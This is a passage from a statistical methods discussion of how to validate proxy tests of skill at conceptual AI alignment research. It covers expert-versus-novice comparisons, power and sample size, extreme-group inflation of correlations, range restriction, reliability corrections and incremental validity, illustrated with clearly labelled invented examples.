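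LMCA has a better procedure. Raters who change their minds after discussion add a new rating with a comment that explains the change, and the original rating stays in the dataset. A contribution study should do the same, recording for each rater and work:

- the first score, which the rater submits before seeing anyone else's
- the revised score, even if it is the same
- the reason for any change, such as a misreading, a missed objection or a different view of the work's importance
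- which raters took part in the discussion

The investigator should calculate reliability from the first scores, because the Spearman–Brown formula holds only if raters' errors are independent. For the contribution score, the revised scores are better only if discussion brought the separate panels' scores closer together. With 60 works and two raters per panel, only a large improvement in agreement would be detectable. It is therefore safer to use the first scores, with clear misreadings corrected, and also report the results with the revised scores.

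## Testing whether the scores separate the two groups

Comparing strong researchers with novices requires only their proxy scores and group labels, so an investigator can do it before anyone has rated past work.

### An invented study of 24 people

Suppose 12 strong researchers and 12 novices take a proxy test with 60 items. For each item, they read two critiques of the same text and choose the better one, so a person who guesses gets about 30 right. In this invented example, the strong researchers average 45 and the novices average 39, with a standard deviation of 6 within each group.

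d = (45 − 39) ÷ 6 = 1.0

Another 24 people would give a somewhat different d. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error, which is the typical size of that sampling error, is approximately

SE = √[(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁ × n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂))] = √(24/144 + 1/48) = 0.43

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.15 to 1.85, so the true difference could be too small to matter or very large.

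To get the AUC from d, assume the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The difference between a random strong researcher and a random novice then averages 6, with a standard deviation of 6√2. The probability that this difference is above zero is

AUC = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Applying the same formula to the ends of the interval for d gives about 0.54 to 0.90. An investigator who has the individual scores can also count. There are 144 ways to pair a strong researcher with a novice, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the strong researcher scored higher, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.76 means about 109 of the 144.

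Even if the true d is 1.0, the groups overlap a lot. About 16% of novices, or two of the 12, would outscore the average strong researcher. A pass mark of 42, halfway between the averages, would misclassify about 31% of each group. The proxy is therefore a poor way to tell whether a particular person is a strong researcher.

### How many people the comparison needs

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. In the invented study, the gap between the averages has a standard error of 6 × √(2/12) = 2.45 items. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed gap has to be at least 2.07 times that, or 5.1 items. If the true gap is 6 items, the observed gap will be 5.1 or more in about 65% of studies this size.

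| True d | Power with 12 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 47% | 26 |
| 1.0 | 65% | 17 |

With 12 people per group and these standard deviations, the gap between groups must be at least 5.1 items, a d of 0.85, to be significant. If the true d is 0.5, every significant result will therefore exaggerate it by at least 70%.

Strong researchers are hard to find, but adding only novices also raises the power. For 12 strong researchers and a true d of 1.0, the power would be about 78% with 24 novices and about 86% with 48. People at the start of their careers are easier to recruit. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers a test that about 394 fellowship applicants took in 2026, although many would know too much about the field to count as novices.

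Matching each strong researcher with a similar novice can also help. With 12 pairs, comparing people pair by pair raises the power from 65% to about 76% if the scores within pairs have a correlation of 0.3. If they are uncorrelated, pairing lowers the power to about 61%, because there are only 12 differences to analyse.

### Why more items cannot replace more people

A longer test can only partly make up for a small sample, because adding items reduces only the variance due to luck. Someone with a 70% chance of getting each item right would average 42 out of 60, but luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 3.5. In the invented study, luck therefore accounts for about 12.6 of the variance of 36 within each group. The other 23.4 comes from real differences between people in the same group.

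| Design | Standard error of the gap | Power if the true gap is 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 per group, 60 items | 4.1 points | 65% |
| 12 per group, 120 items | 3.7 points | 73% |
| 12 per group, unlimited items | 3.3 points | 83% |
| 24 per group, 60 items | 2.9 points | 92% |

Doubling the number of people helps more than making the test infinitely long. An infinitely long test would measure these 12 strong researchers exactly, but they might still be unusually good or weak compared with other strong researchers.

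It is a common mistake to treat the 24 people's 1,440 answers as independent, which hides this problem by reducing the standard error from 4.1 points to 2.4. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups do not really differ, then comes out at about 1 in 30,000. Comparing the 24 total scores instead gives a p-value of about 0.02, or 1 in 50. Published studies sometimes make similar simplifications. In one analysis of finished research projects, Si and colleagues treated every review as independent, although each project had about four reviews.

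### Items that share a text

Items can depend on each other too. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a version of LMCA with 763 human-written critiques of 287 positions, an average of 2.7 per position. Someone who misreads a position may get all of its critiques wrong. If each text has k items, and ρ is the correlation between a person's results on two items about the same text beyond what their general ability explains, then m items are worth only

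effective number of items = m ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the invented proxy has 20 texts with three items each, and ρ is 0.3. The 60 items then carry about as much information as 37.5 independent ones.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tests AI models on proposing and ranking experiments. The models proposed 415 experiments based on seven recent papers. For one paper, the four larger models each worked once as a single agent and once as a team, and all eight attempts began by proposing the same check of an argument in that paper's appendix. Counting these as eight separate pieces of evidence would be misleading, so Kanke calculates uncertainty across the seven papers. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly draw random samples of tasks first, and then of runs within each task.

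### A model for people, items and texts

A model with random effects can handle both kinds of dependence. For each answer, it predicts the log-odds of being right, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log-odds = average + group + person + item + (person × text) + (item × group)

The group term is the strong researchers' average lead over the novices, which is what the investigator wants to know. The other terms after the average are random effects, which means the model treats the people, items and texts as samples from larger populations and estimates how much they vary.

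| Random effect | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| Person | Some people in each group are better than others |
| Item | Some items are harder for everybody |
| Person × text | A person who misreads a text does worse on all of its items |
| Item × group | The strong researchers' lead is larger on some items than on others |

The last term matters most if the investigator wants to know whether strong researchers would also lead on new items. Suppose their lead averages 10 percentage points but varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 points. In percentage points, which are simpler to work with than log-odds, the squared standard error is then 4.1² + 15²/60, so the standard error rises from 4.1 to 4.5. If the lead instead varies between texts and is the same for all three items on a text, the investigator has to divide by the 20 texts rather than the 60 items, which gives a standard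 error of 5.3. The lead is then 1.9 standard errors and no longer significant. The study would show that strong researchers did better on these texts, but not that they would do better on others.

With 24 people, the model can estimate these variations only roughly. The investigator should therefore also report the simple comparison of total scores, and say that it applies to these 60 items. The test is better with more texts and fewer items on each, as far as reading time allows.

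### Permutation tests and preregistration

The calculations so far assume that scores follow a bell curve, but 12 people are too few to confirm this. A permutation test doesn't need this assumption. The investigator reassigns the labels "strong" and "novice" to the same scores in every possible way and calculates how often the relabelled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones.

For example, three strong researchers score 50, 46 and 44, and three novices score 45, 40 and 38. There are 20 ways to label three of the six people as strong. The strong group totals 140 or more in only two of them, so the p-value for a lead this large is 2/20, or 0.10. With 24 people, there are 2,704,156 ways to label 12 as strong, and a computer can check all of them or a random sample. If the investigator matched people in pairs, the test should swap labels only within pairs, which leaves 4,096 ways.

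Neither test gives a trustworthy p-value if the investigator chose the analysis after seeing the scores. Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For this study, the plan should state:

- how many people will take part, and what happens if too few strong researchers accept
- which answer key and scoring rule will decide the main result
- which comparison is the main test
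- when a person or an item will be excluded, with the same rule for both groups
- the smallest d that would make the proxy useful, so that a failure to find a difference can be interpreted

### Picking the best of several proxies

Suppose an investigator gives 24 people five proxies and reports whichever separates the groups best. If each proxy has a true d of 0.5 and their errors are unrelated, the largest of the five observed values will average about 1.0, the same as the result of the invented study. Because the same people take every proxy, the errors will be partly correlated and the exaggeration will be smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the largest observed d would still average about 0.84.

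Results from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) show how much selecting the best scorers can raise measured accuracy. Five researchers on each of five topics predicted which idea in a pair would work better, for 45 pairs in total. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen using the same 45 pairs, raised the figure to 60.0%, which the paper calls a ceiling for human performance. But if five people guess independently on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of them will get about 69% right on average. The 60.0% is therefore no evidence that even the best researchers had any skill at this task.

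Dropping items has the same effect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish the result for every item, because total scores hide faulty items and items that measure something else. This is good advice for a known-groups study too, but 24 people are too few to judge individual items. If the strong researchers' true lead is 10 percentage points on every item, novices will score higher on about 13 of the 60 items by chance. Deleting those 13 would raise the apparent lead on the rest to about 17 points.

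The safest solution is to retest the best-performing proxy or the shortened test on new people, but few strong researchers will be left to recruit. Alternatively, the investigator can require a p-value below 0.01 for each of five proxies, which cuts the power for a true d of 1.0 from 65% to about 38%. For a first study, it seems best to name one proxy in advance and treat any others as exploratory. That proxy could be a combined score with fixed weights, like the index Cooper and colleagues built from three benchmarks.

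### Earlier comparisons of experts and non-experts

The best-known comparison of this kind in AI evaluation is for GPQA, a 2023 set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field and skilled people from outside it tried to answer them. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a guide to benchmarks, reports accuracies of 65% for the experts and 34% for the non-experts, who could search the web. Random guessing would score 25%. The non-experts spent more than half an hour per question and could earn bonuses for right answers, so the gap probably wasn't due to lack of effort.

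GPQA's non-experts were a demanding comparison group because they were skilled people who lacked only the relevant specialist knowledge. The result supports reading GPQA as a test of that knowledge, but its questions have accepted answers, unlike most conceptual alignment questions. The comparison also applies to the full set of questions, whereas Artificial Analysis attaches the 65% figure to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen partly because expert checkers had answered them correctly. That selection would inflate the checkers' accuracy on Diamond.

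*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) is a closer precedent because it compares how well senior and junior people judge research ideas. The 120 ideas came from published management articles, with the methods, results and journal names removed. Participants sorted each idea into one of four levels, and the correct answer was the standing of the journal that published the article. Random guessing would again give 25% accuracy.

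| | Journal editors and board members | Junior researchers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 174 |
| Average ideas rated per person | 8 | 14.5 |
| Average individual accuracy | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote, without ties | 41.6% | 40.8% |

The editors' individual lead of 4.5 percentage points could be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the number of ratings gives a margin of error of about five points either way. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict accuracy among the editors. But with only eight ratings per editor, chance alone gives an editor's accuracy a standard deviation of about 17 points, which could easily hide a modest relationship.

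The study also shows why both groups should have the same exclusion rules. Gong and colleagues excluded junior researchers who spent less than a minute per idea but kept every editor. When they applied a filter to the editors as well, the editors' majority vote fell to 39.7%, just below the juniors' 40.8%.

Either the task is a poor test of research judgement or editors have little better judgement than junior researchers, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A small language model trained on earlier articles and their journals reached 59.2%, so the descriptions did contain some usable information. But the model may have learned which topics and theories prestigious journals tend to publish, rather than good judgement.

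*SciΠvot* (2026) tests judgement at turning points in research projects. Thirteen PhD students and postdocs saw the project's records and two plans, and had to identify which plan was the senior researcher's correction. They were right in 182 of 248 cases (73.4%), with an AI assistant available to explain the material. To make this a known-groups test, an investigator would need to remove the assistant and give the same cases to senior researchers with no connection to the projects.

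### Cook's objection

Medical educators have for decades compared experts with novices to validate tests. *Much ado about differences* (Cook, 2015) argues that these comparisons add little to the case for a test, because experienced doctors differ from trainees in many ways and almost any score that rises with experience will separate them. If staff doctors outscore trainees on a new test, you can't tell from the scores alone whether it measures skill in cardiology, skill in lung medicine or just age.

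Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, give the example of a test that is supposed to measure suturing but measures only sterile technique. Senior doctors would still outscore medical students, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the test measures suturing. Of the 417 studies of simulation-based tests in an earlier review, 306 compared experts with novices, and 138 of those offered no other evidence of validity.

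It is easy to invent a useless proxy for conceptual alignment research that would still separate the two groups. If the task were to match anonymous forum posts to their authors, strong researchers would do far better than novices, perhaps with an AUC close to 1, but the score would measure how much of the forum they had read.

The problem remains even when experts agree on the answers. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 specialists to predict which version of a web page had done better in trials with real visitors. They agreed with each other fairly well (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only 48.5% of their predictions were right. Using the formula for items that share a text, with judges in place of items, the paper estimates that the 15 specialists were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. If an investigator used the specialists' majority opinion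 as an answer key, other specialists would probably outscore novices on it, even though the key was no better than a coin toss at picking the more successful page.

Cook also makes three statistical objections. The first is that studies often compare people at the extremes, while in practice a test has to distinguish people who are much more alike. He cites research on diagnostic tests in which comparing patients known to be ill with a separate healthy group overestimated accuracy by a factor of three. *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator* (2026) similarly compared experienced surgeons with novices. Every experienced surgeon scored above the pass mark and every novice scored below it, but this is little evidence of whether the simulator can distinguish two experienced surgeons.

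His second objection is that a test can misclassify individuals even when the group averages differ. In the invented study, nearly a third of people were on the wrong side of the pass mark.

The third concerns reliability, which investigators sometimes calculate from both groups together. This makes a test look more reliable than it is for people of similar ability. In the invented study, real differences make up 23.4 of the variance of 36 within each group, so the reliability is 0.65. Because the groups' averages differ, pooling the groups adds 9 to both figures and raises the reliability to 0.72.

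### Making the test harder to pass

Cook thinks these comparisons are most interesting when a test fails to separate groups that should differ, or separates groups that should not differ. Cook and Hatala call a failure to find the expected difference powerful evidence against a test. Cook does not conclude that investigators should stop making these comparisons, which are quick and take few resources.

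A failure to separate the two groups counts against a proxy only if the study is large enough to find the expected difference. If the true d is 0.5, a study with 12 people per group will miss it 78% of the time. If the two groups in the invented study had scored exactly the same, the 95% interval for d would run from about −0.8 to 0.8. That would count against a proxy expected to have a d of 1.0, but not against one expected to have a d of 0.5. With 64 people per group, the interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.35, and the same result would be strong evidence against both.

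Investigators can also claim less from comparing the two groups. In *Learning to diagnose collaboratively*, which tests a simulation for medical students, the investigators accept the criticism about grey hair and say they do not rely on the comparison to show that the simulation measures what it should. This is honest, but they then need other evidence that it does.

It is better to add groups that give the proxy more chances to fail. Groups at several levels of experience show when in a career the scores rise. In *Can virtual-reality simulation ensure transthoracic echocardiography skills before trainees examine patients?*, three groups of doctors performed simulated heart scans. On one case, doctors with intermediate experience scored 5.7 points higher than novices for the images they obtained, and experienced doctors scored another 3.2 points higher. The second difference was not statistically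 significant, but its interval, from −0.6 to 7.0, does not rule out a large difference. If scores on a conceptual alignment proxy stopped rising after the first year, that would suggest they reflect familiarity with the field.

Matching the groups removes some of the differences that come with age and education. An investigator can also test directly whether those differences affect scores by comparing groups that should score the same. For example, novices in their forties who are changing careers should score no higher than novices in their twenties with similar degrees. If they do score higher, age or general experience is raising scores, and some of the strong researchers' lead may have the same cause.

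Contrast groups, such as philosophers and engineers, each share some of the strong researchers' advantages. Adding them can't prove that a proxy measures conceptual skill, but a test of sterile technique or forum reading would be much less likely to produce the right results across all the groups than across two.

### What four groups could show

Suppose the investigator also tests philosophers and machine-learning engineers from outside alignment research. The table gives invented average scores out of 60. For now, assume that the groups are large enough for these averages to be accurate.

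| Strong researchers | Philosophers | Engineers | Novices | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 39 | 39 | 39 | Skill specific to alignment, or a shared outlook | Score everyone on a key from another school of thought |
| 45 | 45 | 39 | 39 | General skill with arguments | Add items that need some knowledge of alignment |
| 45 | 39 | 45 | 39 | Technical knowledge | Give everyone a technical briefing and see whether philosophers catch up |
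| 45 | 45 | 45 | 39 | Reasoning ability, education or effort | Compare people with similar reasoning scores and times |
| 45 | 42 | 42 | 39 | A mixture | See whether philosophers and engineers do well on different items |
| 42 | 45 | 39 | 39 | Academic training in argument, or badly chosen strong researchers | Review the items and the nominations |
| 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 | The proxy does not measure the skill, or the groups do not differ in it | Check the key's reliability and whether the items are too hard |

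The first row is the hardest to interpret, even though it looks like the best result for the proxy. Strong researchers could also produce it just by sharing the outlook of the people who wrote the key.

The second row is encouraging. Philosophers have had less chance to absorb the field's opinions, so their high scores would make it less likely that the proxy rewards agreement with those opinions. A developer could use such a proxy to screen AI systems for poor reasoning about arguments, but not to test whether they can apply sound reasoning to facts about how models are trained.

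In the third row, the proxy may still be useful if conceptual work on the topic depends on technical knowledge. But if philosophers catch up after an hour's briefing, the proxy was mostly measuring knowledge that any AI system trained on the literature would already have. The case for using the proxy is weakest in the fourth row, because a general reasoning test might do the same job with less effort.

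If philosophers outscore strong researchers, as in the sixth row, that alone is not enough reason to reject the proxy. Philosophers may be better at the part of research the proxy tests, while strong researchers owe their reputation to something else, such as choosing good problems. The proxy could then measure one skill well even though it is a poor measure of overall research ability.

With 12 people in each group, most of these patterns would be hard to tell apart. If philosophers and strong researchers both averaged 45, the difference would have a margin of error of about five items either way, almost as large as the six-item gap between strong researchers and novices. Testing hundreds of philosophers would reduce the margin only to about 3.4 items, because there would still be 12 strong researchers.

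Comparing each group's p-value against novices would not show whether strong researchers did better than philosophers. If philosophers averaged 43, their four-item lead over novices would not be significant, while the strong researchers' six-item lead would be. But the two-item difference between strong researchers and philosophers would be well within the margin of error. The investigator has to compare those two groups directly, and should name that comparison in the preregistered plan.

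## Estimating how much of the variation in contribution the proxy explains

A correlation (r) measures how closely two scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of variance explained, so a proxy whose correlation with contribution is 0.40 explains 16% of the variance in contribution.

A proxy that explains 16% of the variance in contribution doesn't help much in predicting one person's contribution. Its predictions would have errors only about 8% smaller than guessing the average for everyone, since √(1 − 0.16) is 0.92. The proxy is more useful for comparing people. If proxy scores and contributions both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people will also have contributed more 63% of the time.

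The same proxy can explain 36% of the variance in contribution in one sample and 5% in another, so the investigator has to say which population the estimate applies to. A comparison of strong researchers with novices leaves out everyone in between, so it doesn't give r or r² for the field as a whole.

### What extreme groups do to a correlation

Psychologists have compared extreme groups for more than a century. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) cites an example from 1900, when Alfred Binet gave mental tests to the five most and six least intelligent children in a class of 32.

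To see how such a comparison inflates a correlation, take a proxy that correlates at 0.40 with contribution across the whole field, and compare the top and bottom tenths of contributors. On a bell curve, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for contribution. Its average proxy score is 0.40 times that, or 0.70 standard deviations above the mean, and the bottom tenth is equally far below. The gap is therefore 1.40. The standard deviation of proxy scores within each group is 0.93, so d is 1.40 ÷ 0.93, or about 1.5. For two groups of equal size, the correlation between proxy score and group is

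r = d ÷ √(d² + 4) = 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.60

The proxy appears to explain 36% of the variance, more than twice the true figure. The table repeats the calculation for other groups.

| Groups compared | d | Apparent correlation | Apparent variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom halves | 0.67 | 0.32 | 10% |
| Top and bottom thirds | 0.93 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Top and bottom quarters | 1.08 | 0.48 | 23% |
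| Top and bottom tenths | 1.51 | 0.60 | 36% |
| Top and bottom twentieths | 1.78 | 0.66 | 44% |

Comparing halves gives too low a figure, because it ignores the differences between people in the same half.

Comparing extreme groups makes a relationship easier to detect. Preacher and colleagues accept this design for testing whether a relationship exists, but not for estimating its strength. They also warn that it can hide a nonlinear relationship. For example, a proxy whose scores rise during the first year of research and then level off could still separate novices from strong researchers.

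Preacher (2015) notes that choosing extreme groups does not bias the slope, which here is the number of proxy points that go with each extra unit of contribution. If the proxy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the top and bottom tenths differ by 14 points and the top and bottom halves by 6.4, but both differences equal 4 points per standard deviation of contribution. An investigator with contribution scores for both groups can therefore report the slope.

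A formula that goes back to Karl Pearson converts a correlation in the population into the correlation in a selected sample:

r in the sample = r × u ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

In this formula, u is the standard deviation of the selection variable in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the population. For a sample of the top and bottom tenths by contribution, u is 1.80, so the formula turns a correlation of 0.40 into 0.62. This is slightly above 0.60 because the formula uses the actual contribution scores instead of group labels. Preacher and colleagues suggest using the formula in reverse to undo the inflation, but that requires the spread of contribution in the whole field, which nobody has measured for conceptual alignment.

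### What a narrow sample does

Testing only people of similar standing causes the opposite error, range restriction. If the sample has half the normal spread, u is 0.5, and a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.21. The proxy then appears to explain less than 5% of the variance.

How much the spread narrows depends on how people got into the sample. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) distinguish direct restriction, where an employer hires on the test itself, from indirect restriction, where the employer hires on something else. Hiring the top half of applicants on a test cuts the standard deviation of their test scores to 0.60 of its original value. If the employer instead hires more than a tenth of applicants on something that correlates with the test at 0.50 or less, the standard deviation stays at 0.90 or more of its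 original value.

Alignment organisations are unlikely to have hired people based on their scores on a new proxy, so the range of proxy scores is probably only mildly restricted. The range of contribution may be more severely restricted, because organisations look for reputation and past work.

Selection can also weaken a correlation without narrowing the spread much. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a coding test given to applicants in three cohorts of its fellowship. The test predicted who got in, with AUCs from 0.70 to 0.78. Among those admitted, its correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS treats this as strong evidence against using the test for selection.

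Part of the explanation may be that applicants who got in with weak coding scores had other strengths. In one cohort, 72 of 894 applicants passed. A rough calculation from the AUC suggests that admission narrowed the spread of coding scores by only about 6%. But if whatever decided admission correlated at 0.50 with later performance, a correlation of 0.20 between coding scores and performance among all applicants would shrink to about 0.05 among those admitted. The observed correlation, averaged over the three cohorts, is about −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14, so a true value of 0.20 among applicants is only just compatible with the data.

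The same thing could happen in a study of strong researchers. If some earned their reputation through judgement and others through productivity, the most productive people in the sample may have ordinary judgement, even if productivity and judgement are correlated in the wider field.

Proxies often fail to predict performance among people who have already been selected. Brass and Akabas (2025) report that no applicant metric predicted performance or later research effort in MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors as researchers. Comparing cohorts with different admission rates can help check whether selection has hidden a relationship by narrowing the range of scores (range restriction). According to the discussion of *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, organisers admitted about 15 of 37 and 15 of 40 people in two cohorts, but most of the 22 they interviewed in each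 spring cohort. If range restriction were hiding a relationship, it should be easier to see in the spring cohorts. But even those included only people who had chosen to apply, which may also have narrowed the range.

### Twenty-four people from across the field

An investigator could avoid both errors by recruiting people at every level, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. In a second invented sample, 24 people, ranging from beginners to the best-known researchers, take the proxy, and independent raters score their contributions. The observed correlation is 0.40.

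The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.00 to 0.69, so the proxy could explain between 0% and 48% of the variance. An estimate like the 16% also tends to be slightly too high, because chance alone produces some correlation in a small sample. The usual adjustment reduces it to about 12%. Narrowing the interval to 0.10 either side of 0.40 would take about 270 people.

With 24 people, a correlation has to reach 0.404 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. As with d, reporting only the results that pass this threshold exaggerates the correlation, a problem Yarkoni (2009) describes in small brain-imaging studies. If the true correlation were 0.20, every significant result would be at least double that, and would overstate the variance explained at least fourfold. An investigator should therefore commit in advance to publishing the estimate whatever it is.

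The sample size is realistic, since Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts. Neither Cooper and colleagues nor Baig and colleagues report how their raters' judgements relate to the raters' own research.

The closest figures come from MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, which concerns research plans that fellows write during the programme. Reviewers' scores for the plans had rank correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in three cohorts of 72 to 98 people. The scores' correlations with the number of papers fellows later published were between −0.04 and 0.04. MATS notes that the correlation with mentors' ratings fell from cohort to cohort, but the drop could easily be due to chance. Most of the fellowship's work is not conceptual, and writing a plan with a mentor's help is a different task from judging arguments. Still, these results are a reason not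 to expect a correlation of 0.40 by default.

### Correcting for unreliability

Noise in either score weakens the correlation between them. If the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without it. Take a reliability of 0.65 for the proxy and 0.63 for the contribution score, the value for four raters whose individual ratings have a reliability of 0.3:

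corrected r = 0.40 ÷ √(0.65 × 0.63) = 0.40 ÷ 0.64 = 0.625

The proxy would then explain 39% of the variance instead of 16%. Correcting the interval widens it to 0.00–1.08. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a perfect one.

Which correction to use depends on the question.

| What the investigator corrects for | Correlation | Variance explained | Question it answers |
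|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 16% | How well does this proxy predict these raters' scores? |
| Noise in the contribution score | 0.50 | 25% | How well does this proxy predict the scores that a very large panel would give? |
| Noise in both | 0.625 | 39% | How well would a perfectly reliable version of the proxy predict them? |

The 25% figure is the relevant one for using the proxy as it stands, because its scores will still be noisy. The 39% figure is useful for deciding whether a longer version of the test would be worth building.

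The correction is legitimate when both reliabilities come from people like those in the sample and account for the right sources of error. Cook's warning about pooling the two groups also applies here. Preacher and colleagues describe a 15-item scale with a reliability of 0.81 across everyone, 0.88 in the top and bottom quarters combined, and 0.35 within the top quarter alone. A reliability from one of these groups would therefore give the wrong correction for another.

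The 0.63 accounts for disagreement between raters but not for differences between works by the same researcher. With the invented variances from the discussion of contribution scores, the reliability would be only 0.42 if four raters judged a single work by each researcher. The corrected correlation would then be 0.77, and the proxy would appear to explain 59% of the variance.

Halo has the opposite effect. MATS (2026) reports that a single factor, overall quality, accounts for 60–70% of the variance in mentors' ratings of four supposedly separate qualities. Estimating reliability from the agreement between one mentor's four ratings would therefore make the correction for unreliability too small.

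A more serious problem arises when the people who rate contributions share the outlook of the people who wrote the answer key. The shared outlook inflates the correlation before any correction, and dividing by 0.64 enlarges that inflation.

Reliability also doesn't show whether raters agree on the right thing. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* raises this objection to corrected correlations for intelligence tests. Treating a corrected value as the true correlation between two constructs assumes that the scores measure those constructs, which the correlation was supposed to help establish. The same applies here, so the investigator should report the uncorrected figure first and describe the corrected one as an estimate of agreement with a larger panel of similar raters.

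### What the proxy adds to reasoning, experience and writing

A proxy that correlates with contribution may only provide the same information as a measure that is easier to collect. Incremental validity is the extra variance in contribution that the proxy explains after controlling for other measures. The obvious controls are general reasoning ability, years of experience and writing skill. Writing skill matters because raters see contributions mostly in written form.

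Take reasoning alone. If a reasoning test correlates at 0.35 with contribution and 0.50 with the proxy, the two tests together explain

(0.40² + 0.35² − 2 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50²) = 0.19

The reasoning test explains 12% of the variation in contribution by itself, so the proxy adds about 7 percentage points, less than half of its original 16%. A study of 24 people would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting an addition of that size. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 100 people.

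Adding experience and writing skill makes the estimate worse. In a sample of 24, four measures unrelated to contribution will together explain an average of 17% of the variance by chance (4 ÷ 23). In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, features of fellows' applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 people. MATS seems to have used five features for the earliest cohort and nine for each of the other two. That many useless features would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% by chance. MATS did not test its equations on new people, so they would probably predict less well in another cohort.

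Even several hundred people may be too few to show whether a proxy adds predictive value to existing measures. In MATS's research-taste test, 393 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Their test scores and main application scores were about equally good at predicting whether mentors would rank them (AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62). The two scores were almost uncorrelated, which suggested that combining them could improve predictions. But according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the more useful part of the test raised the AUC by only about 0.05, with an interval that just included zero. Some mentors also apparently knew the test results when they ranked people, which could have raised the test's AUC.

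Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that a measure can appear to capture something new when it doesn't, because the test used as a control is unreliable. Larger samples make this error more likely. Suppose the proxy measures only reasoning ability, with a reliability of 0.65, and true reasoning ability correlates at 0.50 with contribution scores. A reasoning test with a reliability of 0.60 will then explain 15% of the variance in those scores, and the two tests together will explain 19%. The proxy adds 4 percentage points only because it is a second noisy measurement of reasoning. This gain would usually not be statistically significant in a study of 24 people, but it almost always would be in a study of 1,000. In some conditions, Westfall and Yarkoni find false positive rates close to 100%.

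They recommend models that estimate each test's reliability along with the relationships between the tests. These models need far more people than a first study could recruit. A small study can at least use a longer reasoning test and show how its result changes with the assumed reliabilities.

Statistics also can't show whether reasoning is a rival explanation or part of the skill, which is the same problem as in matching novices on reasoning. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that the same correlations fit a model where the control variable causes both scores and a model where one score affects the other through the control variable. The investigator should therefore report the variance explained both with and without the control.

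### When a few people contribute most of the total

Contribution to a young field is probably very unequal, and r² can then be very low, as in the earlier example with two founders. In the extreme case, one of the 24 people has made the only contribution that matters. The correlation then depends entirely on that person's proxy score:

r = (founder's score − average score) ÷ (standard deviation × √23)

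The correlation is 0.42 if the founder scores two standard deviations above average and zero if the founder's score is average, whatever the other 23 people did. With a proxy reliability of 0.65, luck on the day could easily change the correlation by 0.1.

The problem persists in large samples. Assume that the proxy correlates at 0.40 with the logarithm of contribution, and that these logarithms follow a bell curve. The table shows what happens as contributions become more concentrated.

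| Share of all contribution that comes from the top tenth of contributors | Variance in log contribution explained | Variance in raw contribution explained | Average contribution of the top tenth on the proxy, compared with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 16% | 9% | 1.9 times |
| 59% | 16% | 4% | 2.5 times |
| 76% | 16% | 1% | 3.2 times |

The share of raw variance that the proxy explains falls almost to zero even as the proxy becomes more useful for finding people who contribute a lot. Most of the raw variance comes from a few enormous contributions whose size no test could predict precisely, but high scorers are still much more likely to make them. A low r² on raw contributions is therefore weak evidence against a proxy.

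There is little data on how concentrated contributions are in AI safety. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that the median fellow in four of its older cohorts had one to three papers, while average citations ranged from 33 to 46. A few papers may therefore account for many of the citations, but we can't tell how many from averages, and citations are a poor measure of conceptual work.

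For a first study, the main result should use logarithms or ranks, and the investigator should choose between them before anyone sees the scores. Logarithms need a rule for people whose contribution is zero, such as adding a small fixed amount to everyone's contribution score. If there are many novices, the size of that amount can change the result. Ranks avoid this problem but treat the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between any other adjacent places. The investigator should also check whether the result changes without the largest contributor, and report how the top two or three contributors scored if that would not identify them.

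### How well tests predict performance at work

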